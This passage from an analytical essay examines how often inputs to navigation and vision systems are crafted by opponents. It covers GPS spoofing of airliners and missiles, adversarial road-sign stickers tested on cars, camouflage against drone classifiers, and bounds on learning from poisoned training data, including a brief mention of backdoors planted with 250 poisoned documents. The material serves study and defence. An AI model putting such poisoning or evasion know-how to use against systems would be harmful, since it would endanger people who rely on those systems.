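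Measuring by time gives lower figures than counting flights. A ten-hour flight that receives false signals for half an hour counts as an affected flight, but it receives them for only 5% of its flying time. The effects can last longer than the signals, though. IATA found that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover.

Figures for ships are even less certain. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) estimates that one cluster of false positions in the Gulf of Mexico affected between 13 and 1,196 vessels at its peak.

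### A jet near Kaliningrad

Commercial aircraft broadcast their GPS position about twice a second, so anyone with a suitable radio can see the position their receivers have computed. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these broadcasts to reconstruct the flight of an Embraer ERJ-135 jet on 9 March 2025. As the jet passed Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast, it lost its position, probably because of jamming. It then broadcast a false position in Kaliningrad, later lost that position too, and finally broadcast its true one again.

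The sudden jump revealed the spoofing, because no airliner can move that fast. Lo and colleagues determined where the jet had really been using multilateration, which calculates an aircraft's position from when its transmissions reach several ground stations. This method doesn't use the position reported in those transmissions, so false GPS signals don't affect it. It also detected a slight turn that the researchers would have missed by drawing a straight line between the last true position and the next one.

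A Qatar Airways A350 that passed the same day reported positions that traced three-quarters of a circle over Kaliningrad and then a line straight north. In an earlier case, a Boeing 787 reported a false position near Smolensk in western Russia, and the gap between its GPS altitude and its barometric altitude changed abruptly. Barometric altitude comes from air pressure, which a radio signal can't alter.

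The broadcasts don't show what the pilots did. Hunt reports that crews sometimes silence the ground-proximity alarm, disconnect the aircraft's clocks from GPS and navigate by ground-based systems. On 6 April 2026, a Finnair crew met interference while landing at Kirkenes, in northern Norway, and had to make a second attempt.

### A missile in an empty field

Ukraine uses its Lima system to jam and spoof Russian weapons. On the night of 28 March 2026, a Kinzhal ballistic missile, which flies at over five times the speed of sound, got past Ukraine's other defences and landed in an empty field. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* attributes the miss to Lima, citing the commander of Night Watch, the unit that operates it.

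404 Media's *Ukraine Is Jamming Russia's 'Superweapon' With a Song* describes how the operators jam the missile's receiver with a signal that contains a song, then send false signals that give its position as Lima, Peru. In *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles*, the same commander describes smaller shifts of several kilometres. If the false signals place a missile 5 kilometres north of its true position, its guidance system will steer it about 5 kilometres too far south.

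Russian weapons can also navigate by tracking their own movement or by comparing sensor images with stored ones. But the Kyiv Independent reports that they default to satellite signals when these are available. The Kinzhal may therefore have had better information on board that it didn't use. Only the crash site revealed the error, when it was too late to correct the missile's course.

The evidence that spoofing caused the miss is weaker than it is for the jet, because it comes from people who build and operate Lima. Trench Art's *Jamming With Music, Ukraine Is Throwing Russia's Hypersonic Missiles Miles Off Target* (2025) cites a satellite image of a crater where another Kinzhal reportedly missed an air base. The image supports the claim that the missiles are missing their targets, but jamming alone could also cause that.

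### Channels the spoofer can't reach

Both cases involved a source of information that the false signals couldn't affect. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, which a computer uses to calculate how far the vehicle has moved from a known starting point. They receive no signals, so a spoofer has nothing to imitate, but their errors accumulate. *Ukraine's latest defense against Russian missiles* puts the error for Russian long-range weapons at about 2 kilometres per 100 kilometres. If jamming covered the last 50 kilometres of a flight, a missile would miss by about a kilometre, which could save a power station but perhaps not a city.

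Terrain matching corrects such errors by comparing camera or radar readings of the ground with a stored map. It doesn't work over open sea, and cloud can block a camera's view. Airliners can use ground-based radio beacons, and pilots can ask air traffic control to confirm their position. In July, EASA (2026) added standard phrases for these conversations to its safety bulletin.

Some instruments that seem independent of GPS still rely on it. An airliner's terrain warning system has its own map of the ground but usually takes the aircraft's position from GPS, so a false position can set off a "pull up" alarm at a safe altitude. Receivers check satellite signals against each other, which exposes a single bad signal, but Aviation Week's *Spoofing* notes that a sophisticated spoofer can evade this check by imitating the geometry of the real satellites. If the false signals all agree, only a comparison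 with another kind of sensor can reveal the spoofing, and formal results on majority corruption suggest that even this requires enough uncorrupted sensors.

Another option is to reject false satellite signals at the receiver. Real signals arrive from all over the sky, while a spoofer's usually come from one direction. A controlled reception pattern antenna adjusts how it combines the signals from several small antennas so that those from a suspicious direction cancel out. With n small antennas, it can generally block up to n − 1 directions. Users can also now authenticate the data from Europe's Galileo satellites, but this may not stop a spoofer who rebroadcasts genuine signals.

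An independent channel also helps only if it works well enough at the time. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny, in southern Russia, where fog made it difficult to land using beacons. After two failed attempts to land, they turned back, and the plane later crashed, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president has said Russian air defence missiles were responsible. Figuet doesn't think interference was the main cause, but he says it kept the crew from landing where they had planned.

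### Antennas against jammers

Russia and Ukraine have adapted to each other several times over these antennas. CEPA's *How Russian Drone Developers Outpace the West* reports that early Geran-2 drones had four-element antennas, which worked well until Ukrainian jamming and spoofing improved. In early 2024, Russia gave its glide bombs an eight-channel version called Kometa. Night Watch's commander says in Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer* that his team responded with "eight-fold jamming coverage".

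In early 2025, Russia began fitting drones and missiles with upgraded Kometa antennas, which made Lima less effective. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Equipping Aerial Bombs with 12-Channel Kometa Antennas* describes a 12-channel antenna, made in April 2025, for glide bombs. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new air defense system convinces Russian missiles they are in Peru*, Ukrainian engineers responded after several months of laboratory work with Lima Quant, which adds high-frequency signals meant to disorient the new antennas. A supplier to Russia has since unveiled a 32-element antenna, as Militarnyi's *Supplier of CRPA Antennas for Russian Drones Unveils New 32-Element Model* reports.

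This is opponent-driven drift, since each side was responding to the other's last change. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a faster pace in Russia's drone programme as a whole, where battlefield experience changes production within weeks. New antennas and jammers probably take longer to develop than new tactics.

Civil aviation adapts even more slowly. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) defines "short-term" actions as taking one to three years. It notes that a standards group has only just started to evaluate multi-element antennas for aircraft. Russia and Ukraine could go through several more rounds of countermeasures before airliners carry the kind of antenna found on the early Geran-2.

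That delay would matter more if the signals reaching airliners changed as fast as the weapons do. Lo and colleagues found that Russian spoofing patterns outside Kaliningrad tended not to change much. The amount of interference has changed more. Around the Baltic, the share of flights affected rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025. With flights sorted only into affected and unaffected, that is a total variation distance of about 0.2, compared with 0.31 for Russia's switch to jet drones. Little of this rise was probably a response to anything the airlines did.

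### Whose opponent is it?

Spoofers usually aren't aiming at airliners. Lo and colleagues infer the likely targets from the size of the false tracks. Tracks in Russia are 2 to 11 kilometres across, which suits cruise missiles or large drones, while those in Myanmar are 60 to 400 metres across, which suits the small commercial drones that opponents of the junta fly. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* found that false ship positions off Gaza coincided with air defence and drone activity.

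On a strict reading, a false signal aimed at a drone is a crafted input for the drone but only an accident for an airliner that also receives it, because nobody meant to change the airliner's output. But both receivers compute a wrong position for the same reason, and the same defences would help both. The intent isn't always clear. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), thinks interference from places far from the front, such as Kaliningrad, is more likely to be offensive. Some civilians spoof too, including several ships that broadcast false positions when leaving Russian ports, probably to hide where they were.

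Scene control doesn't separate civilian from military users either. Within range, a spoofer can control almost everything that arrives by satellite while leaving every other channel untouched. Against an airliner with working beacons and a barometer, the attack is at about step two on the scale, because the spoofer has added false items to a scene that other people control. Against a cheap drone that navigates only by satellite, the same attack is at step four, whether the drone is military or civilian.

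The share of satellite navigation signals that are hostile depends mainly on where the receiver is, and the damage depends on what other sensors it can use. Whether the user is a soldier determines neither. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that jamming near the Strait of Hormuz targets up to 1,000 ships a day and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation. A military aircraft far from any conflict may meet no interference.

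Civilians tend to have one advantage, which is that other people want to help them. An airliner's crew can ask a controller where they are, but a missile over enemy territory can't get that help, and the enemy can switch off or falsify any beacon on the ground. The advantage depends on location, since a military aircraft over its own country can call a controller too.

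## Cameras: altered road signs and disguised military targets

To mislead a camera, an opponent usually has to change something in front of it. This could mean putting a sticker on a stop sign or, as at a Russian air base, tyres on the wings of bombers.

### How a pattern changes the answer

A very simple image classifier would multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight, add up the results to get a score, and report a stop sign if the score was above zero. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and scores 5. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers the score, these small changes together reduce it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10, to −5, so the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

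Real classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how much each pixel affects the score. To alter every pixel, the attacker would have to break into the camera or its data link. A sticker changes only a few pixels but can change them a lot. If it covers 500 pixels whose weights average 0.02 and changes each pixel by 0.8, the score falls by 8, which is enough to change the classification.

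An adversarial pattern only works if it reaches the camera roughly as the attacker designed it. At twice the distance, a sticker covers a quarter as many pixels and its fine details blur together. A different angle distorts it, and sunlight changes its colours. *Rogue Signs* (2018) notes that attacks on digital images don't carry over directly to the real world, and describes patterns designed to survive some of this distortion. The researchers also altered harmless signs, such as advertisements, so that a classifier took them for traffic signs.

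### From stop signs to commercial cars

The best-known experiments, published in 2018, used strips of tape to make a classifier misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The researchers tested the tape on academic models, although Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* told its military readers that it had tricked self-driving cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's system.

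Later tests on commercial cars each covered only one model until Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented recent models from popular brands and tried to hide a stop sign and a 25 mph limit sign from them. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which made five combinations of car and sign.

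The researchers didn't know how the cars' software worked, so they designed their stickers using two public models and hoped they would also work on the cars. Three published attacks gave them 30 combinations, and they tested each in three drives at 5 mph across a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Success on other models, in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
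|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes involved the same car and the stop sign, and both worked in all three runs. With so few runs, the observed 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. The original success rates did not predict which attacks would work, since the attack with the highest rate failed on every car.

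Wang and colleagues think one reason for the low rate is that most of the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the attack works with probability a at each of n independent moments, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is aⁿ. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once, so its chance of success is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. Over 20 moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds only 12% of the time, while a fake sign that works only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 88% of the time.

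Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that the stickers fooled did have it. The slow speed may also have helped the cars detect the signs. Covering the last 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but only about 4 at 25 mph. If the car has one chance per second to detect the sign, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign for the whole distance about 10% of the time at 5 mph and 66% at 25 mph. Successive views of a sign are not fully independent, so the true gap is probably smaller.

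Researchers have continued to design attacks on sign recognition, such as the one in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The 6.67% figure therefore applies to three older methods, and an attacker could now use better ones.

### Why so few real signs are hostile

The hostile share on real roads is probably close to zero, even though anyone can walk up to a road sign. Nobody seems to have published a count. But if a country had ten million road signs and cars passed all of them equally often, 1,500 signs would have to carry patterns meant to fool a classifier to match the European card fraud rate of 0.015%. Ordinary graffiti wouldn't count, even if it confused a car. Anyone could photograph that many altered signs, yet the well-documented cases come from researchers.

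The most likely reason altered road signs are rare is that attackers gain little from them. A thief can buy a television with a stolen card, but someone who hides a stop sign from a car's camera gets nothing from the crash. A vandal who wants a crash can steal the sign so that no car or human driver sees it, whereas a sticker may work on only one model of car, and the vandal can't choose which cars pass. Even if 0.015% of signs were hostile, at a success rate of 6.67% only about one sign in 100,000 would mislead a passing car.

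This low share depends on attackers' motives, so it could rise quickly if someone found a way to profit from these attacks. As with web pages, it is also a poor measure of the risk to anyone an attacker has singled out.

### Tyres on bombers, stripes on trucks

An army has a motive to mislead cameras because the enemy may destroy a vehicle it recognises. In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. Some observers thought the tyres were padding against drones, but they may have been meant to mislead the cruise missiles Ukraine had begun receiving, which compare an infrared image of the target with stored images.

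In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* took this as official confirmation that Russia was using the tyres to confuse missile seekers. Her remarks describe the effect on software, and she didn't say how she knew what Russia intended. The explanation is still plausible, particularly as Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, which padding would not explain.

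More recently, in late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of military trucks with white stripes over their dark green paint. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks and at least two distinct patterns. One blogger said the stripes were an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, said the purpose was "almost certainly to complicate drone targeting", according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*. This evidence comes from bloggers and outside experts, but it is stronger than the evidence for the tyres because people on Russia's side gave the same explanation.

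Neither trick needs the calculations used to design the stop-sign stickers. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that the stripes make the trucks look unlike the images a classifier was trained on. He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because the drones' developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. Stripes could then make a truck easier to recognise, since few civilian trucks have them.

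This would be opponent-driven drift, and the outcome depends on which side can change faster. In Moore's example, a model takes six months to adapt to the tyres, and the next day the enemy puts something else on the planes. She wanted users to be able to label new images and retrain the models themselves.

### What each opponent controls

Russia is at step three on the scene-control scale here, and someone who alters a road sign is at step two. But an army does not have more control in every respect.

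| Part of the scene | Army disguising its vehicles | Person altering a road sign |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Its own vehicles and any dummies it builds | One sign at a time, real or fake |
| Appearance | Paint, covers and markings | The face of the sign |
| Place | Most of its own positions | Only for fake signs |
| Timing | When its vehicles move or stay hidden | When to alter the sign, but not who passes |
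| Terrain and weather | No | No |
| Bystanders | Mostly no | No |
| Camera's distance and angle | No | Largely predictable from the road |
| Choice of sensor and moment of attack | No | No |

A vandal altering a road sign has an advantage over someone disguising a truck from a drone. Cars approach the sign from one direction, in a known lane and with their cameras at similar heights, so the vandal can design a sticker for that view, whereas a drone may see the truck from any side and any altitude.

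Armies can partly get round some of these limits. They can wait for cloud, and they may be able to make civilians on the road look like soldiers. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute give a hypothetical example of such a disguise in an article for the Modern War Institute. An army paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime, so that its enemy trains a classifier on pictures of vehicles with stars. When war comes, the army removes the stars from its own vehicles and paints them on civilian ones.

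The opponent's choice of sensor is harder to overcome. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the stripes' effect depends partly on how drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also reduces the truck's heat signature. Human pilots are another check on such disguises. Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) notes that humans still fly battlefield drones remotely, and a pilot is unlikely to mistake a striped truck for anything else.

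### RAND's Jeep

The most detailed public test of these limits is a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, which examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from American military AI. They concluded that many attacks in the academic literature would be very hard to carry out in real military operations, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide the object.

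The first experiment measured how much an attacker needs to know, using a simple classifier and a standard set of small images. The classifier was right 73% of the time on ordinary images. An attacker with a perfect copy of it cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18%, so secrecy gave little protection against digital attacks.

The attacks were much weaker outdoors. Zhang and colleagues attached printed patches to a Jeep and laid others along its route, while a drone filmed from up to 400 feet. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of the three detection models. The patches had cut detection almost to zero in digital tests, but in the field they could disrupt it only at low altitude, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from above about 100 feet. To work at realistic surveillance distances, a patch might have to be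 the size of a football field, which is too large to use on anything that moves.

Video makes hiding a vehicle harder still, for the same reason that a car's memory does. The researchers calculated that even if a patch worked on 99% of frames, the system would recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is one frame in 100 at 30 frames per second. If the frames were independent, the vehicle's chance of staying hidden for ten seconds would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

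The researchers also simulated metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots on radar images. Reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detection model's average precision from 57% to 32%, while reflectors scattered at random had no effect, so the attacker gained only by choosing where to put them. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its average precision back to 56%.

The study covers hiding, not decoys, and its detection models are now several years old. It also rests on the assumption that the camera is far away. A drone attacking a truck has to come close enough for its camera to pick up even a fine pattern, and broad stripes probably remain visible at greater distances than the detailed patches on the Jeep. The finding also doesn't mean that armies rarely craft inputs, because the "cheaper" methods include ordinary camouflage, which is also crafted if it is meant to fool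 a classifier. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that an attacker who can get into the computers around a model will often find that easier than fooling the model mathematically.

### SABER

Tests in battlefield conditions might settle some of this, but few exist. DARPA, the US military's research agency, explains in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the model. To fill this gap, DARPA set up a programme called SABER, which is assembling a "red team" to play the enemy and attack military AI systems in realistic exercises.

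Bastian's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) sets out two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. The attacking team can combine physical objects with hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI itself. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team has to consider effects on several sensors, and will get different amounts of information about the target so that DARPA can see how much access matters. According to the plan, the two vehicles also differ in viewpoint, because the ground vehicle follows predictable paths while the drone can approach from any direction.

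Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C).

For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If the weights are equal, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, then P is 0.6 and R is about 1.9. An attack that slows it to 6 km/h raises R to about 2.3, a gain of 23%, which would meet the programme's target of 20% for the third experiment. But cutting C from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise R by the same amount with the vehicle still moving at 12 km/h. A rise in R would therefore not necessarily mean that the vehicle was easier to mislead.

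DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet. The latest news is from May, when Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract for work that includes physical attacks and field tests. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper from August, still lists tests with jamming, spoofing and blocked sensors as next steps for military autonomy. It warns that testing a model only in normal conditions gives no evidence of how it will behave when an enemy is present.

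### Choosing which inputs to craft

The hostile share gives every crafted input equal weight, but an opponent who controls the scene can choose the inputs that matter most. Suppose a surveillance system sees 1,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers, and the enemy has enough paint to disguise ten vehicles. The hostile share is 1% whichever ten it paints, but picking them at random would disguise only 0.1 launchers on average, while painting the launchers would disguise all ten.

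Part of this difference disappears if we weight each input by how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a mistake about a launcher does 100 times as much harm as one about any other vehicle. The ten disguised launchers then account for 1,000 of a total weight of 10 × 100 + 990 = 1,990, so the weighted hostile share is about 50%. If the ten disguised vehicles were chosen at random, it would average 1%. Scene control is therefore partly a reason to weight inputs when calculating the hostile share.

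Civilian attackers can also choose their targets. A vandal can pick the stop sign at the most dangerous junction, and an attacker can write a web page for one particular AI agent. But the vandal can't add important signs or move the junction, whereas an army decides how many launchers to bring and where to park them.

Weighting still misses inputs that an opponent withholds, such as launchers kept in a shed until the drone leaves. The red stars raise a similar problem. The tanks are unaltered on the day of battle and escape detection because of what the army let its enemy photograph years earlier, so a count of altered vehicles that day would include only the civilian ones.

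## Where a larger hostile share changes what is possible

In the settings discussed so far, a larger hostile share mostly had gradual effects. Filters raised fewer false alarms and missed more attacks, and it became worth giving up more accuracy for a robust model. A threshold would be a share at which a defence stops working altogether. There are several such thresholds in statistics and learning theory, but they occur at different shares.

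### Nine sensors

Suppose nine sensors measure the distance to a ship that is about 100 kilometres away. If eight report 100 and an opponent makes the ninth report 1,000,000, the mean is 111,200. An opponent who controls a single sensor can move the mean as far as they like.

The median, the middle value after sorting, is much harder to move. Suppose five honest sensors report 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, and the opponent makes the other four report 1,000,000. The median of the nine readings is 102, which is still an honest reading. But if the opponent also makes that sensor report 1,000,000, the median becomes 1,000,000.

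An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad readings that can push it arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the breakdown point of the median of n readings as (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n. For nine sensors, that is 5/9.

They also prove that no better rule exists among those where adding 50 to every reading adds 50 to the answer. An example with ten sensors shows why. Five report about 100 and five about 1,100. The ship could be at 100, with an opponent adding 1,000 to half of the readings, or at 1,100, with an opponent subtracting 1,000 from half. The readings are the same either way, so no software could tell the two cases apart.

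One half is therefore a real threshold, but only for this task. To judge how well sensors agree, an operator might use the median distance of the readings from their median. Davies and Gather give an example with eleven readings, five of them 1.3, in which this measure is 0.2. Changing one of the other six to 1.3 reduces it to zero, so the sensors seem to agree perfectly. The limit can also be lower for positions on a map. Suppose a rule for combining reports has to pick the same place however the map is rotated, rescaled or stretched in one direction. If three reports form an equilateral triangle, the rule has to choose the triangle's centre, and one false report can move that centre anywhere.

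When fewer than half the sensors are hostile, the damage depends on how much the honest sensors disagree. With four bad sensors, the opponent could push the median only as far as 102. If the honest readings had ranged from 50 to 150, the opponent could have pushed it to 150.

The calculation also assumes that the opponent has to corrupt the sensors one by one. If a ship carries nine satellite receivers, one spoofer can mislead all of them, so the hostile share can jump from zero to 100%. Adding a backup sensor of another type would therefore help more than adding a tenth receiver.

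### Learning from corrupted examples

A group of sensors combines inputs at the moment of use. An opponent can also corrupt the examples from which a classifier learns. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a well-known limit for this case. In their model, each training example is honest with probability 1 − b, and otherwise the opponent supplies any example with any label. The opponent knows the right answers and the state of the learning program, and has unlimited computing power. They showed that, in the worst case, no learner can guarantee an error rate below

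b / (1 − b)

on honest inputs, however many examples it collects.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simple proof, which works like this. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 photographs of lorries, and the opponent supplies 200 of them. The other 800 are correctly labelled, and show 600 open lorries, which are civilian, and 200 covered lorries. The classifier has to learn whether covered lorries are military. All 200 of the opponent's photographs show covered lorries with the wrong label.

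The classifier now receives 200 photographs of covered lorries labelled "military" and 200 labelled "civilian". It would receive the same mix if the correct label were the other one. Whichever label it gives covered lorries will therefore be wrong in one of the two cases, and it will misclassify 25% of the honest inputs. Adding a million photographs in the same proportions would not break the tie. In general, if covered lorries are a share e of the honest photographs, an opponent who supplies a share b of all photographs can create a tie when b = (1 − b)e, so e = b/(1 − b).

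At a hostile share of 5%, the forced error is about 5.3%. At one third it is 50%, which is no better than guessing between two labels.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that the apparent threshold at one third depends on requiring the classifier to give a fixed answer. If the classifier tossed a coin for each covered lorry, it would mislabel about half of them whichever label was right, so its error rate would be 12.5% instead of 25%. Blanc proved that learners that randomise their answers can bring their error arbitrarily close to half the Kearns-Li bound with a reasonable number of examples. Earlier researchers had reduced it only to six-sevenths of the bound without using an enormous number of examples.

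| Hostile share of training examples | Worst-case error, fixed answers | Worst-case error, randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 33.3% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

A learner that randomises its answers can do better than guessing until half of its examples are hostile. At that point, the opponent can contradict every honest example, so any fixed answer could be wrong every time.

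At lower shares, the forced error rises smoothly with the hostile share. A user who can accept a 10% error rate from fixed answers needs a hostile share below 9.1%, and one who can accept only 1% needs a share below 0.99%. These limits come from the users' requirements, so they don't mark a point at which learning changes.

Even a tiny forced error can matter if it falls on the cases the system exists to catch. The European card fraud rate is 0.015%, so a filter that approved every payment would have an error rate of 0.015%. If an opponent controlled the same share of the filter's training examples, the forced error would also be about 0.015%. In the worst case, the filter could then be no better than one that approves every payment.

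### Why real systems can do better or worse

The Kearns-Li bound describes an opponent who knows everything and honest inputs that suit the attack perfectly. In the example, all the disagreement concerns one common type of lorry. Real opponents may not know which cases are in doubt, and a defender who inspected a few covered lorries could break the tie. Blanc also shows that fixed answers can do about as well as randomised ones when no single input is common.

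Accidental errors are much easier to handle. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the example. A rule whose true error rate is R will then disagree with the labels at a rate of

η + R(1 − 2η).

If accidental errors make 30% of labels wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, and a rule with a true error rate of 10% disagrees with 34%. The better rule still fits the data better, so it can be identified with enough examples. At 49% wrong labels, the two rules disagree with 49% and 49.2% of the labels, and the guarantee that Diochnos gives requires 2,500 times as many examples as it would with correct labels. At 50%, the gap disappears. Accidental errors therefore have a threshold at one half, although the number of examples needed becomes very large before that point.

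At a share of one third, a learner can reach any desired accuracy if the errors are accidental, but an opponent may be able to limit a fixed rule to 50% accuracy. Intent alone doesn't explain the difference, since Diochnos shows that an opponent who can only decide whether to flip the labels of randomly selected examples makes learning no harder than accidental flips do. The damage in the lorry example comes from the opponent choosing what the photographs show.

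Opponents who can also choose which honest examples to destroy do even more damage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 honest photographs show covered lorries. By changing the labels on 50 of these, the opponent creates a tie over 10% of the inputs while corrupting only 5% of the examples. Against this kind of opponent, Blanc gives a general error limit of twice the hostile share for fixed answers. For randomised answers, the limit is one and a half times the share, or equal to the share if the learner already knows how common each kind of input is. At a 5% hostile share, these limits are 10%, 7.5% and 5%. This is one of the few results that quantify part of what scene control adds.

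Some learners can tolerate a much smaller hostile share than the general bound allows. Kearns and Li consider rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once, such as "has wheels and has a cover". If the learner sees only examples that satisfy the rule, it can reliably reach an error rate of e only when the hostile share is below e/(n − 1), where n is the number of possible conditions. With 101 possible conditions and a target error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1%, compared with 9.1% under the general bound. An army that trains a classifier only on pictures of enemy vehicles might face this kind of problem.

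*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts that Leslie Valiant, who devised this model of learning, suggested in 1985 that learning might be feasible only at very low error rates. He was largely right about malicious examples, because the share a learner can tolerate is roughly proportional to the error rate the user will accept.

### Training data and inputs at use

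The b in the Kearns-Li bound is the share of training examples that an adversary has corrupted, which is different from the share of hostile inputs that a mail server or an air-defence system receives. A spam message labelled "spam" is a crafted input, but it is not a corrupted training example, because the filter can learn from it what spam looks like. A server whose mail is 80% spam can therefore have a b close to zero if its labels are right.

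Retraining on data from the field connects the two shares. Suppose 40% of the drones in an attack are decoys, and the defenders retrain their classifier on records of that attack. If they label one decoy in 20 as an armed drone, b is 2% and the worst-case error is about 2%. If they examine no wreckage and label every decoy as armed, b is 40%, which is past the point where a fixed rule can be no better than guessing. The hostile share is the same in both cases, so the difference in b comes entirely from the quality of the labels.

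When crafted inputs arrive after training, a large hostile share doesn't necessarily spoil the answers to honest inputs. A classifier that judges each photograph separately gives an honest photograph the same answer whether or not the other 99 in a batch of 100 are honest. The hostile share still affects how many of the classifier's alarms are real, but there is no threshold like the median's, because the classifier doesn't combine its inputs. A system that merges many reports into one picture of the battlefield does combine them, so it is more like the median of the nine sensors.

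The bound also does not rule out attacks that need only a tiny hostile share, such as the backdoors from 250 poisoned documents, because it covers only the average error on honest inputs.

### When most of the data are false

Once half of the data are hostile, the false data can look exactly like honest data that support a different answer, so a learner can't identify the right answer from the data alone. But Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that a learner can often still produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning.

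Suppose a navy receives 1,000 reports of a ship's position, and only 200 are honest. The honest reports cluster around the true position. A false position needs about as many reports to look equally plausible, so the 800 false reports can support about four false positions. The navy is left with about five plausible positions, including the true one. Scattered false reports don't form a convincing cluster, and false reports close to the honest ones do little harm.

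If α is the honest share, the list needs roughly 1/α entries. The best entry also becomes less precise as α falls. Charikar and colleagues show that when the learner is estimating a mean, this entry's error grows roughly in proportion to σ/√α, where σ measures how spread out the honest data are. If the honest share fell from 20% to 5%, the list would grow from about 5 entries to about 20, and the best entry's error would roughly double.

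A few verified examples can then identify the right candidate. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the length of the list, so going from 5 candidates to 25 only doubles it. In the ship example, one reliable sighting from a patrol aircraft might be enough. The verified examples have to come from the same source as the honest data, so a sighting of a different ship would not help.

These results hold only when the honest data are reasonably well behaved, and the limits differ for other problems. One such problem is finding a flat surface of k dimensions, within a space of d dimensions, on which the honest data lie. Charikar and colleagues cite a proof that this is computationally hard when the honest share is below k/d. If k is nine-tenths of d, the problem is hard once more than 10% of the data are hostile. They also cite proofs that learning a straight boundary between two classes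 can be computationally hard at any hostile share above zero.

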